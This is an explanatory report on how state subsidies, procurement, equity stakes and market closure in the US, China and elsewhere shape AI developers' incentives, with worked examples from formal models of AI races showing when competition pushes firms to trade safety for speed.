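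The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt frontier models to national-security work. That same month the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, to offer for AI data centres and the power plants to run them, and the president ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

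### Chinese support

China's national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, for a total of close to $100 billion. The finance ministry and the large state banks provided much of the 2024 money. The fund buys stakes in chip companies, so the Chinese state owned shares in its chip industry long before the American government bought a stake in Intel. In January 2025 a separate fund of about 60 billion yuan began investing in AI itself.

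For China's 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. It also wants companies and public services to use AI throughout the economy, under a programme called AI Plus. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for the uptake of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used, so a country could meet them with models well behind the frontier.

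Local governments in China pay part of developers' running costs. Aaronson cites a report from March 2024 that 17 cities had promised start-ups "computing vouchers" to rent time in state-run data centres. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The state also creates demand for domestic products. Under Document 79, a directive from 2022, state-owned firms in fields such as energy and finance have until 2027 to switch away from foreign software, and they must report their progress every quarter.

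### Sovereign AI programmes elsewhere

Other governments have smaller budgets, and most have more modest aims.

| Place | Main support | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each | Training frontier models |
| South Korea | About 530 billion won ($390 million) for a contest between domestic teams | Models with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leaders |
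| Japan | Over 10 trillion yen ($65 billion) by 2030 for chips and AI together | Mainly domestic chips, cloud computing and models for local use |
| India | About 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years | Cheap compute for start-ups and models for Indian languages |
| Saudi Arabia | A planned $40 billion from its sovereign wealth fund | Data centres, Arabic models and stakes in foreign developers |
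| United Arab Emirates | State-backed investment in a very large data-centre campus | Hosting American models, alongside its own open-weight ones |

Announced totals often mix public and private money. The European Union announced €200 billion for AI, of which companies pledged €150 billion. The AI Now Institute notes that even the combined plans of the Union and its member states are small compared with private investment plans in the United States.

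Only the European and South Korean programmes clearly aim at or near the frontier. Bego observes that countries such as Brazil, Pakistan and Vietnam mix American and Chinese products, adopt cheap open-weight models and keep only the most sensitive systems under domestic control. She expects more governments to pay a "sovereignty premium" by accepting a more expensive or weaker product from a supplier they trust. A country that does this is no longer competing to build the best model, although it may still shut foreign firms out of part of its market.

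### How support changes a firm's choices

A subsidy makes it cheaper for a firm to release a model sooner if the subsidy grows with the resources the firm uses. Suppose a developer could release a model three months earlier by renting $10 million of extra compute, but would earn only an extra $7 million. It would not rent the compute. If a voucher covers half the rent, the developer pays $5 million and the earlier release becomes worthwhile. A fixed grant that the developer receives either way would not change this calculation, unless the developer had been too short of cash to rent the compute.

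The same voucher also makes safety tests cheaper, because they run on the same machines. Whether it favours speed over safety depends on how the developer uses the extra compute, and a race gives the developer a reason to choose speed. It is plausible that the Chinese vouchers had this effect, but the evidence shows only that cities offered them to offset high computing costs. Subsidies for chip factories affect developers even less directly, because a factory takes years to build and any developer allowed to buy its chips benefits, including rivals.

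Guaranteed government purchases reduce the sales a developer would lose if its product proved unsafe. Suppose a developer with annual sales of $100 million has a 10 percent chance of a hidden defect that would drive away every customer who is free to leave. If all customers can leave, the expected loss is $10 million, so a $6 million test that would catch the defect is worth buying. If the government guarantees $60 million of the sales, the expected loss falls to $4 million, and the test costs more than it would save.

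State purchases today rarely protect an AI developer from losing sales over an unsafe product. OpenAI's government contract was capped at $200 million, a small sum for a company with annual revenue of about $10 billion when it won the contract. China's Document 79 covers far more buyers, but they can still switch between Chinese suppliers, so an unsafe product can still cost its maker sales. That threat would weaken most in a market with a single domestic supplier.

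A government can also punish an AI company it buys from for being cautious. Bego cites Anthropic to show what a company risks by refusing its home government's demands. In April 2026, the United States still designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which could bar the government and its contractors from working with it. Bego warns that when governments and AI companies depend on each other, both could feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush harmful systems into use, but she gives no example of a release hastened by this pressure.

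A national champion may expect the state to rescue it after a failure. Its owners would then expect to keep the gains from a risky release but bear only part of the losses, so the release would look better to them than it should. The AI Now Institute argues that the idea of an arms race with China makes leading American companies "too strategically important" to fail, and Bego expects governments to come under pressure to bail such companies out.

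There is little evidence that AI developers count on a government rescue. Intel is the closest case, since it lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and sold shares to the government in August 2025. But its troubles were commercial, and the government had already promised the money. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for the industry. He reasoned that the country had at least five frontier developers, and that others would replace any that failed. By that reasoning, developers should expect rescue most in a country with only one national champion. The kind of failure the state would cover also matters, since a promise to lend money after an investment slump wouldn't necessarily protect a company whose model had injured people.

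Part-ownership creates a different problem, because a government can lose money by strictly regulating a company it partly owns. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a delayed release cut a company's value by $10 billion, a 5 percent stake would lose $500 million, a small sum for the US Treasury. Political interests could matter more, particularly if voters received payments from a fund that held the shares.

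Officials may also have a personal financial interest in the companies their government backs. According to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026), accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March, months after the government's purchase had driven up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets.

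A government that owns shares in a company may also be able to restrain it. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that a stake may give the government a say in a company's decisions, depending on the terms, and warns that this can politicise those decisions. The American government has almost no such power at Intel. By contrast, a Chinese state entity owns only 1 percent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary but can appoint one of its directors, which officials could use to demand either more caution or more speed.

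A firm that a government calls strategic can argue that any rule that slows it down helps a foreign rival. Companies have made this argument for years, and the AI Now Institute records its use against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. In the institute's earlier collection of essays, Max von Thun writes that the wish for European champions led some policymakers to undermine safeguards in the European Union's AI Act.

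China may be a similar example. In 2020 its government warned 27 large internet companies that they were breaking competition rules. It then fined some of them and blocked several large share offerings and mergers. Aaronson writes that by 2022, with growth slowing, President Xi Jinping was promising to help such companies create jobs and compete internationally.

These cases show that the argument is common and that officials sometimes repeat it. It is harder to tell how often it decides the outcome, because American technology bills also face ordinary lobbying and a divided Congress, and Xi also faced a weak economy.

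### Support with safety conditions

Governments can attach conditions to any of these forms of support, and already do so for other purposes. Companies that accept CHIPS Act grants, for example, may not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. A government could also require a developer to pass independent safety tests before it receives subsidised compute. The developer would then lose money by skipping the tests, and if every recipient faced the same condition, none would fall behind its subsidised rivals by complying.

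American policy on federal land shows how easily a government can drop such conditions. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease sites for AI data centres. His order set security standards for the data centres and called for evaluations of the national-security implications of models developed there. Trump revoked it six months later and issued the order on faster permits. The government still offers the land, but without the obligations in Biden's order. It also gave up conditions on an earlier grant to Intel when it took shares in the company. Fortune observes that grants carry conditions that these shareholdings lack.

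Procurement rules can require safety directly. Since April 2025 the White House budget office has told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and stop using systems that fall short. A supplier that wants federal customers therefore has a reason to test early. But the policy exempts national-security systems, where rivalry with China is likely to matter most.

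Public testing bodies, such as the American and British ones that examined Fable 5, make it easier for developers to be cautious, because specialists with no financial interest in a release do some of the testing at public expense. The European Union's "AI factories", supercomputing centres for start-ups and other users, also offer facilities for training, testing and validating models. Matt Davies, in the AI Now Institute's collection, warns that the British body could end up providing voluntary services to large companies. Voluntary testing can reveal a danger, but the developer still decides whether to delay the release until it is fixed.

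### The dispute over AI nationalism

Aaronson objects that many of these policies help one country at others' expense. She borrows the term "beggar-thy-neighbour" from the economist Joan Robinson, who used it in 1937 for currency and tariff policies that protected jobs at home by destroying them abroad. In AI, a government can exclude foreigners from subsidised computing, require local suppliers or withhold chips. The European Union's AI factories serve only European organisations. But governments can support a domestic industry without discriminating against foreigners, as Japan did when it opened its data-sharing schemes to foreign companies.

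Aaronson argues that poorer countries suffer most. They can't match the subsidies, so they have to buy AI services from the countries that can, and they have less chance to build systems suited to their own needs. She also expects the policies to backfire at home, since companies sheltered from foreign rivals have less reason to improve. The evidence she cites on this is mixed. Studies of Chinese import competition found that it encouraged innovation in Europe but reduced it in the United States. A World Bank study found that American export controls reduced innovation in both the United States and China.

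Her argument is mainly about trade and development, but it bears on safety in one respect. She suggests that foreign firms may compete by offering more trustworthy or more open AI, and a closed market loses that competition. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that customers can recognise a safer product and will choose it.

The AI Now Institute is more concerned about who benefits within each country. Its 2024 collection describes a "de-risking state", which creates a profitable market for private companies while the public bears most of the risk. Because a few companies control compute, even programmes meant to widen access tend to send money back to them. The American government's pilot scheme for academic researchers, for instance, relies partly on resources that AI companies donate. The institute also asks why AI should come before other public needs, such as school lunches or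 home healthcare. If the institute is right, government support strengthens the companies best able to resist regulation.

Defenders of domestic capacity reply that dependence on foreign suppliers is already dangerous. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, to press Kyiv into a minerals deal. Bego describes how the threat alarmed governments in Europe, where companies buy about 70 percent of their cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In a March 2026 poll, 86 percent of Europeans thought it plausible that the United States would suddenly restrict their access to critical technology.

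The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* links the growth of American investment in minerals companies to China's export controls on rare earths in April and October 2025. *The Shareholder State*, also from the Council, argues that public finance is necessary because markets would build alternative supplies too slowly, and China can tighten supply once competing producers have left the market. Such investment may work because, according to Akimitsu, the deposits of every mineral with reported reserves are spread across more countries than the refineries are. Countries could therefore reduce their dependence by building refineries, even where antitrust law can't reach the foreign suppliers.

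Aaronson accepts that national efforts to promote AI are understandable, so the disagreement is partly about methods. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) supports public purchasing and industrial policy for countries other than the United States and China, but rejects the claim that these countries are in an arms race. It recommends that they find their weak points, support open models and enforce competition law.

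The fear of losing access to American software is a good reason to have a second supplier, but a much weaker reason to rush to build the most capable model. A government with this fear needs systems good enough to keep its hospitals and ministries running, and these can be a year or more behind the frontier. The Dutch defence ministry's plan for its own secure cloud is a safeguard of this kind. A government that wants its industry to dominate has more reason to value speed. American policy has made "global AI dominance" an explicit goal since January 2025, and Lutnick welcomed the Intel deal as a way to reinforce the country's dominance in AI.

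## Why competitors in a race cut safety

A disaster would hurt the winner of an AI race as well as the loser, so it isn't obvious why any competitor would accept more danger to win. Much of the formal work on this problem builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016.

### The model

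Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which covers everything that helps it finish early except skipping precautions. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first.

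Only the winner deploys its AI. With probability s the AI works, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster for everyone. The payoffs are as follows, where e is enmity.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − e |
| Disaster, whoever wins | 0 |

A team that wins with safety s therefore expects a payoff of s, and each losing team expects (1 − e)s.

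Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, under three conditions: no information, where teams know nobody's capability, including their own; private information, where each team knows only its own; and public information, where every team knows everyone's. They argue that AI developers in 2013 were close to the no-information condition, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

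### Why the leader gives up safety

Public information is the easiest condition to work through. The leader is ahead of the next team, the follower, by Δ (delta), the difference between their capabilities. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. If it goes just below, it wins and expects a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when

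s − Δ = (1 − e)s

which gives

s = Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. If it chose a higher level, the follower would gain by undercutting it. The leader has no reason to go lower, because that would add danger to a race it is already winning.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The follower thinks a rival's victory is no better than a disaster, so it would take any risk to win, and the leader has to cut safety far enough to beat a follower that takes no precautions. If enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.3. It gains nothing by doing so, because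 its expected payoff from losing is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

In this second example, both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1, while the follower's would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. But the follower could then get almost 0.8 by cutting its safety to just below 0.8 and winning, so an agreement to be safe would need some means of enforcement.

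The derivation does not settle the follower's safety level, because a follower that is certain to lose never deploys anything and so has no reason to care how safe it is. It could choose zero even at an enmity of 0.4, which would force the leader down to 0.2. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) resolves this by adding luck, so that the follower sometimes wins and bears the consequences of its choice. As the role of luck shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, as in the original paper, and the follower's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e. In the example these are 0.5 and 0.3.

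### More teams and more information

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. With public information, n teams and a maximum capability no greater than the enmity, it is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so each extra team tends to bring the top two closer together. A higher μ spreads the teams out and makes skipping precautions less decisive. When μ is larger, the formula needs another term, because some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe.

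The formulas in the paper give these risks when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Private information can create an exception, because only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. In later models, such as Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), the effect of competition also depends on the firms' resources.

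Surprisingly, the race is always at least as dangerous when teams know something about where they stand as when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". A team that knows a rival is just behind can be sure that a small cut in safety would change the result, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether it would.

However, the risk isn't always higher when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 78 percent under private information and 67 percent under public information. Under public information, a team that sees it has a comfortable lead has less reason to cut safety, even if its capability is low.

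Luck strengthens this effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues turn scores into chances of winning with the same kind of formula that Gan uses for arrival dates. Their decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a small lead helps. When enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public information about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if m is above about 6, at which a score lead of 0.1 gives odds of about 1.8 to 1. In a less decisive race, secrecy does not reduce the danger, because undercutting a close rival on safety gains too little to justify the risk.

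### How closure raises enmity

In an open market, a country whose developers lose the race can still buy the winner's product, invest in the winning company and learn from its methods. Suppose these benefits are worth 60 percent of winning. Enmity is then 0.4, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 runs a 50 percent risk of disaster. If the market closes and the benefits fall to 10 percent, enmity rises to 0.9 and the risk to 78 percent. The percentages are invented, but in the model, closing the market raises the risk because the trailing developer has less to gain from losing and takes more risk to catch up, so the leader cuts safety to stay ahead.

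*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyzes a policy in which developers promise in advance that the winner will give away a share of any enormous profits. If all developers value the recipients as highly as their own victory, giving away half the prize halves the effective enmity. At an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, that would lower the risk from 80 to 60 percent. The benefit is smaller if developers care less about the recipients. An open market also shares the prize, without requiring a promise.

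Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. The leader's safety therefore depends on how badly the follower would fare if it lost. If American developers are ahead, an American ban that denies Chinese users the benefits of an American victory makes the American developers less safe. The ban may also lengthen the American lead, which would make them safer. If the ban doubled the follower's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the lead would also have to double to keep safety at the same level.

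Enmity also has sources other than trade. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish existing hostility from the harm to a state's security when a rival gains a powerful technology. They suggest that the United States would not have accepted the same risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. An open market would do little to reassure a government that expects the winner to use AI against it.

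A company and its government may also have different levels of enmity. Because China blocks ChatGPT, a Chinese chatbot developer could keep many of its customers even if OpenAI built the best model, while the Chinese government would lack access to that model. The argument that closed markets make a race more dangerous is therefore strongest where the government influences release decisions, or where its support depends on the company beating foreign rivals. A protected company that makes its own decisions might become less willing to take safety risks.

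Access also has to be dependable to lower enmity. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 gives other governments a reason to discount the benefits of an American victory. American companies have less reason to fear losing access after a Chinese victory, as long as Chinese developers keep releasing open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded.

### More than one winner

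Several AI companies can sell their models at the same time, and coming second may be quite profitable. In the model, this is equivalent to lower enmity, which makes the race safer but leaves some incentive to hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can still lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's deployment. Closure would weaken this reason to wait if it made it harder to see what had gone wrong abroad.

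Several deployments also create several possible sources of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a case where overall risk depends on the loser's safety as well as the winner's. If the two count equally and enmity is 0.9, states with no information about capabilities choose a safety level 45 percent lower than when only the winner's safety counts, provided they were not already choosing complete safety. Each state now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, which is another form of the hazard externality. Racing is therefore still dangerous without a single winner, but how dangerous depends on whether the competitors mainly share the prize or the risk.

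### Cheaper safety and customers who care

In the original model, each unit of safety lowers a competitor's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by only k units, the same derivation gives a leader's safety of Δ/(ke). Better testing tools that halved this reduction would lower the risk in the first example from 80 to 60 percent. If safety didn't lower the score at all, competitors would have no reason to cut it.

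Safer technology can encourage states to take bigger risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If states have been avoiding the most dangerous versions, making those versions safer can tempt states to deploy them, which offsets some or all of the safety benefit.

In the original model, the leader is always least safe when its lead is smallest. In the paper's model, when enmity is high, a follower that is behind but still capable may gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand, and the danger falls if it catches up. Whether close races are the most dangerous therefore depends on how followers can compete, but high enmity is dangerous in both models.

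If buyers prefer safer products, extra sales also offset part of a developer's cost of safety, k. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) includes this effect in a model of a repeated race, where developers caught ignoring safety lose that round's sales. Those sales matter much less when the final prize is far larger, so customers restrain a company that depends on next year's revenue more than one that expects to win the whole market.

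### Choosing more than once

Real developers can watch each other and change course. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said it would be hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask when firms could stop without a binding agreement.

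In one model, two firms improve their technology until they choose to stop for good, and each sees immediately when the other stops. Further progress raises a firm's profits but also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose that going further alone would raise profits by 5 percent a year. Once the risk of disaster reaches 5 percent a year, a firm whose rival has stopped will stop too. Each firm knows this about the other, so neither continues past that point. The firms may still go further than a monopolist would, but they don't keep going until a disaster happens.

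This restraint depends on each firm being able to see when a rival has stopped and trusting that it might stop. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

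*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, allows firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 4 percent a year if both race at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast. Slowing to the pace of safety research lowers each firm's profit growth by 2 percentage points a year and removes the risk. Two equally capable firms therefore do better by slowing down if racing would bring a disaster risk of more than 2 percent a year.

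In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing companies, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

The conclusion about information changes most when firms can respond to each other. Knowing a rival's progress tempts teams to undercut each other on safety when they choose only once, but it can let them hold back together when they choose repeatedly. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes a restrained pace harder to sustain. A closed market that hides each side's progress could therefore prevent restraint even if enmity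 stayed the same.

Safety warnings can speed up a race. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that a developer that warns of a dangerous capability also reveals that it may have made progress. He reports that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In his model, a rival can speed up after a warning even though the warning confirms the danger. But if a developer's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when the warning removes more danger than the faster rival adds, so voluntary warnings still lower the overall risk. If there are outside rewards for warnings, a developer might warn even when the rival's response adds more danger than the warning removes.

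## What more competitors and more subsidy do to the risk

Industrial policy can create new competitors in a race, such as South Korea's subsidised teams, and give existing ones more money and compute. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more competitors usually mean more danger. But each team's capability in that model is random, so it can't be used to study how a team would use a subsidy. In newer models, firms choose how to use their resources.

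### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first. Putting more into safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe, which would hurt every firm.

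If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. A monopolist that moves money from speed to safety loses only time, while a firm with rivals also loses some of its chance of winning. A firm with rivals also reduces the total risk less by being cautious, because with ten equal firms, each firm's choices affect only a tenth of that risk.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the chance that a firm's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its resources the firm put into speed. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if a rival wins safely and −1 in a catastrophe. A firm that put everything into speed would take ten years on average to finish, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. The equilibrium results are as follows.

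| Firms | Risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff when someone finishes | Risk if every firm has ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 0.14 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −0.12 | 28% |

A firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning safely minus the risk of catastrophe. With three firms, each has a 25 percent chance of winning safely and faces a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is zero. Three is therefore the critical market size in this example. With more than three, the firms still race, even though each expects the race to leave it worse off.

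Firms stay in the race because dropping out wouldn't protect them. If one of the five dropped out, it would give up its 15 percent chance of a safe victory and still face a risk of about 27 percent from the others. Dziuda gives this explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. It may explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such leaders may sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would ease the pressure on each of them.

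Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe if the market is smaller than the critical size, but raises the risk if the market is larger.

The toy example suggests why. When a firm moves resources to speed, it takes some chance of winning from its rivals and brings the end of the race closer. An earlier end benefits firms in a small market, because each expects to gain from AGI, but it harms firms in a crowded one. If all firms have plenty of resources, the race will end soon anyway, so one firm's effect on the date matters less. Firms in a small market then have less reason to hurry and spend more of their resources on safety, while firms in a crowded market have less reason to hold back.

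Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can afford both speed and safety. Many industrial policies do the reverse and pay for new entrants. In the toy example, adding a fourth firm with the same resources as the other three raises the risk only from 25 to 26 percent. But it also takes the market past the critical size, so a later subsidy to all four firms would increase the risk instead of reducing it. Nobody knows the critical size for the real AI industry, which depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for a firm compared with losing, and on how much safety money can buy.

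Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public developer to the race can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to UChicago News, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful, and Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Even if private firms changed nothing, a public developer would lower the risk by sometimes winning. For example, if private firms carry a 27 percent risk and a public developer with a 5 percent risk wins one race in five, the overall risk is about 23 percent. A national champion that a government funds to dominate the industry would not have this effect.

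### The prize and the hazard externality

Gan separates and quantifies two reasons for haste, the prize for winning and the hazard externality. The model covers a "takeoff period" from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field of science. Each lab devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. An extra year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds, but a slower lab is also exposed to the danger at each level for longer.

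Suppose a lab is deciding whether to take one more month. The delay costs it r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later. It also costs the lab some of its chance of the prize, which is worth κπ(N − 1)/N. Here N is the number of labs, κ is how much early arrival helps, and π (pi) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In return the lab reduces the danger, but only by 1/N of what would happen if every lab took the extra month. So it accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all labs would reduce the danger by at least

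Nr + κπ(N − 1)

A common rule that set the same research share for every lab would delay them all together. Some lab would still win the prize, so the industry as a whole would lose only r. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, a racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 percent for each month of delay. The common rule requires only 0.25 percent. Gan's calculations give these results:

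| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

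These are illustrations, not estimates of the actual danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and the model's contribution is to compare that race with other arrangements. If the full-speed race carries a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the prize explains less than half of the difference on average. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes labs spend half their compute on research.

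The effect of extra labs also depends on whether each lab is assumed to add danger of its own. In the table, the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are, so another lab adds danger only by making its rivals hurry. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case Gan calculates.

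Subsidies can raise or lower the risk in this model, depending on what a lab must do to get them. Each lab has some value that it keeps if it loses the contest but that a catastrophe would destroy. In the main case, the prize is worth three times this value and the risk is 75 percent. Tripling the prize raises the risk to 81 percent, while tripling the value that every surviving lab keeps lowers it to 49 percent. A government that promises its largest contracts to whichever lab leads increases the prize, while one that gives every lab a steady income gives them all more to lose. A steady income slows the race only if labs would lose that income in a catastrophe, so a promise to rescue a lab after a disaster would not have the same effect.

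Support for safety research lowers the risk less than one might expect. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the risk in a race would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The drop would be limited partly because the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, at the expense of customers. Under a common rule, the same safety spending would lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

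Restraint by a single lab also achieves little. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about such commitments, because in their model rivals slow down when a firm convincingly promises to be careful. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what labs keep anyway.

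### Shared findings at home and abroad

In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, partly because none of them could get ahead. Sharing also removes the hazard externality. When three labs work separately, a lab that does more research gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger. If they share everything, the lab's extra research brings its arrival forward by only a third as much, because each lab contributes a third of the common effort. The lab then weighs a third of the benefit against a third of the danger, so it makes the same trade-off as the industry would.

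A lab would gain a head start by delaying publication, and keeping its research secret would give it a private reason to speed up. Developers of Chinese open-weight models can do both, because they can use a model and the research behind it before releasing anything.

A government that closes its market and treats AI as a strategic asset will not want its labs to publish findings that foreign rivals can use. Gan points out that sharing only among domestic labs would require limits on foreign access, but does not include foreign rivals in the calculation. If the labs in each of two equally matched countries shared everything at home and nothing abroad, each country would behave much like a single lab, and the 53 percent risk found for two racing labs would be a rough guide. Sharing at home would end the race within each country but not the race between them, so most of the danger that sharing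 could have removed would remain.

### Subsidies when firms can respond to each other

The labs in Gan's model choose once and can't react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, and a subsidy may determine whether they can hold back together. A firm's profit grows at a rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a rate β when its rival's does. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed.

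Suppose the risk of disaster is a constant yearly percentage whenever capability is ahead of safety. If the firms slow down together to the pace of safety, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, so they can sustain this pace only if the risk is at least that high. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the risk exceeds (1 − g)α.

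With α at 6 percent, β at 2 percent and safety moving half as fast as capability, the two thresholds are 2 and 3 percent a year. Here is how three kinds of government policy would move them:

| Policy | Change in the model | Risk needed to sustain restraint | Risk above which racing is no longer an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% | 3% |
| Rewards for greater capability | α rises to 8% | 3% | 4% |
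| Support that speeds up safety research | g rises to 0.75 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Protection from a rival's progress | β falls to 1% | 2.5% | 3% |

The numbers are again invented, but the directions of the effects follow from the formulas. At a risk of 2.5 percent, a reward for capability would make lasting restraint impossible in this model, while faster safety research would rule out racing. In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. Here, better safety research makes racing less attractive, because a firm gives up less by advancing no faster than safety research does.

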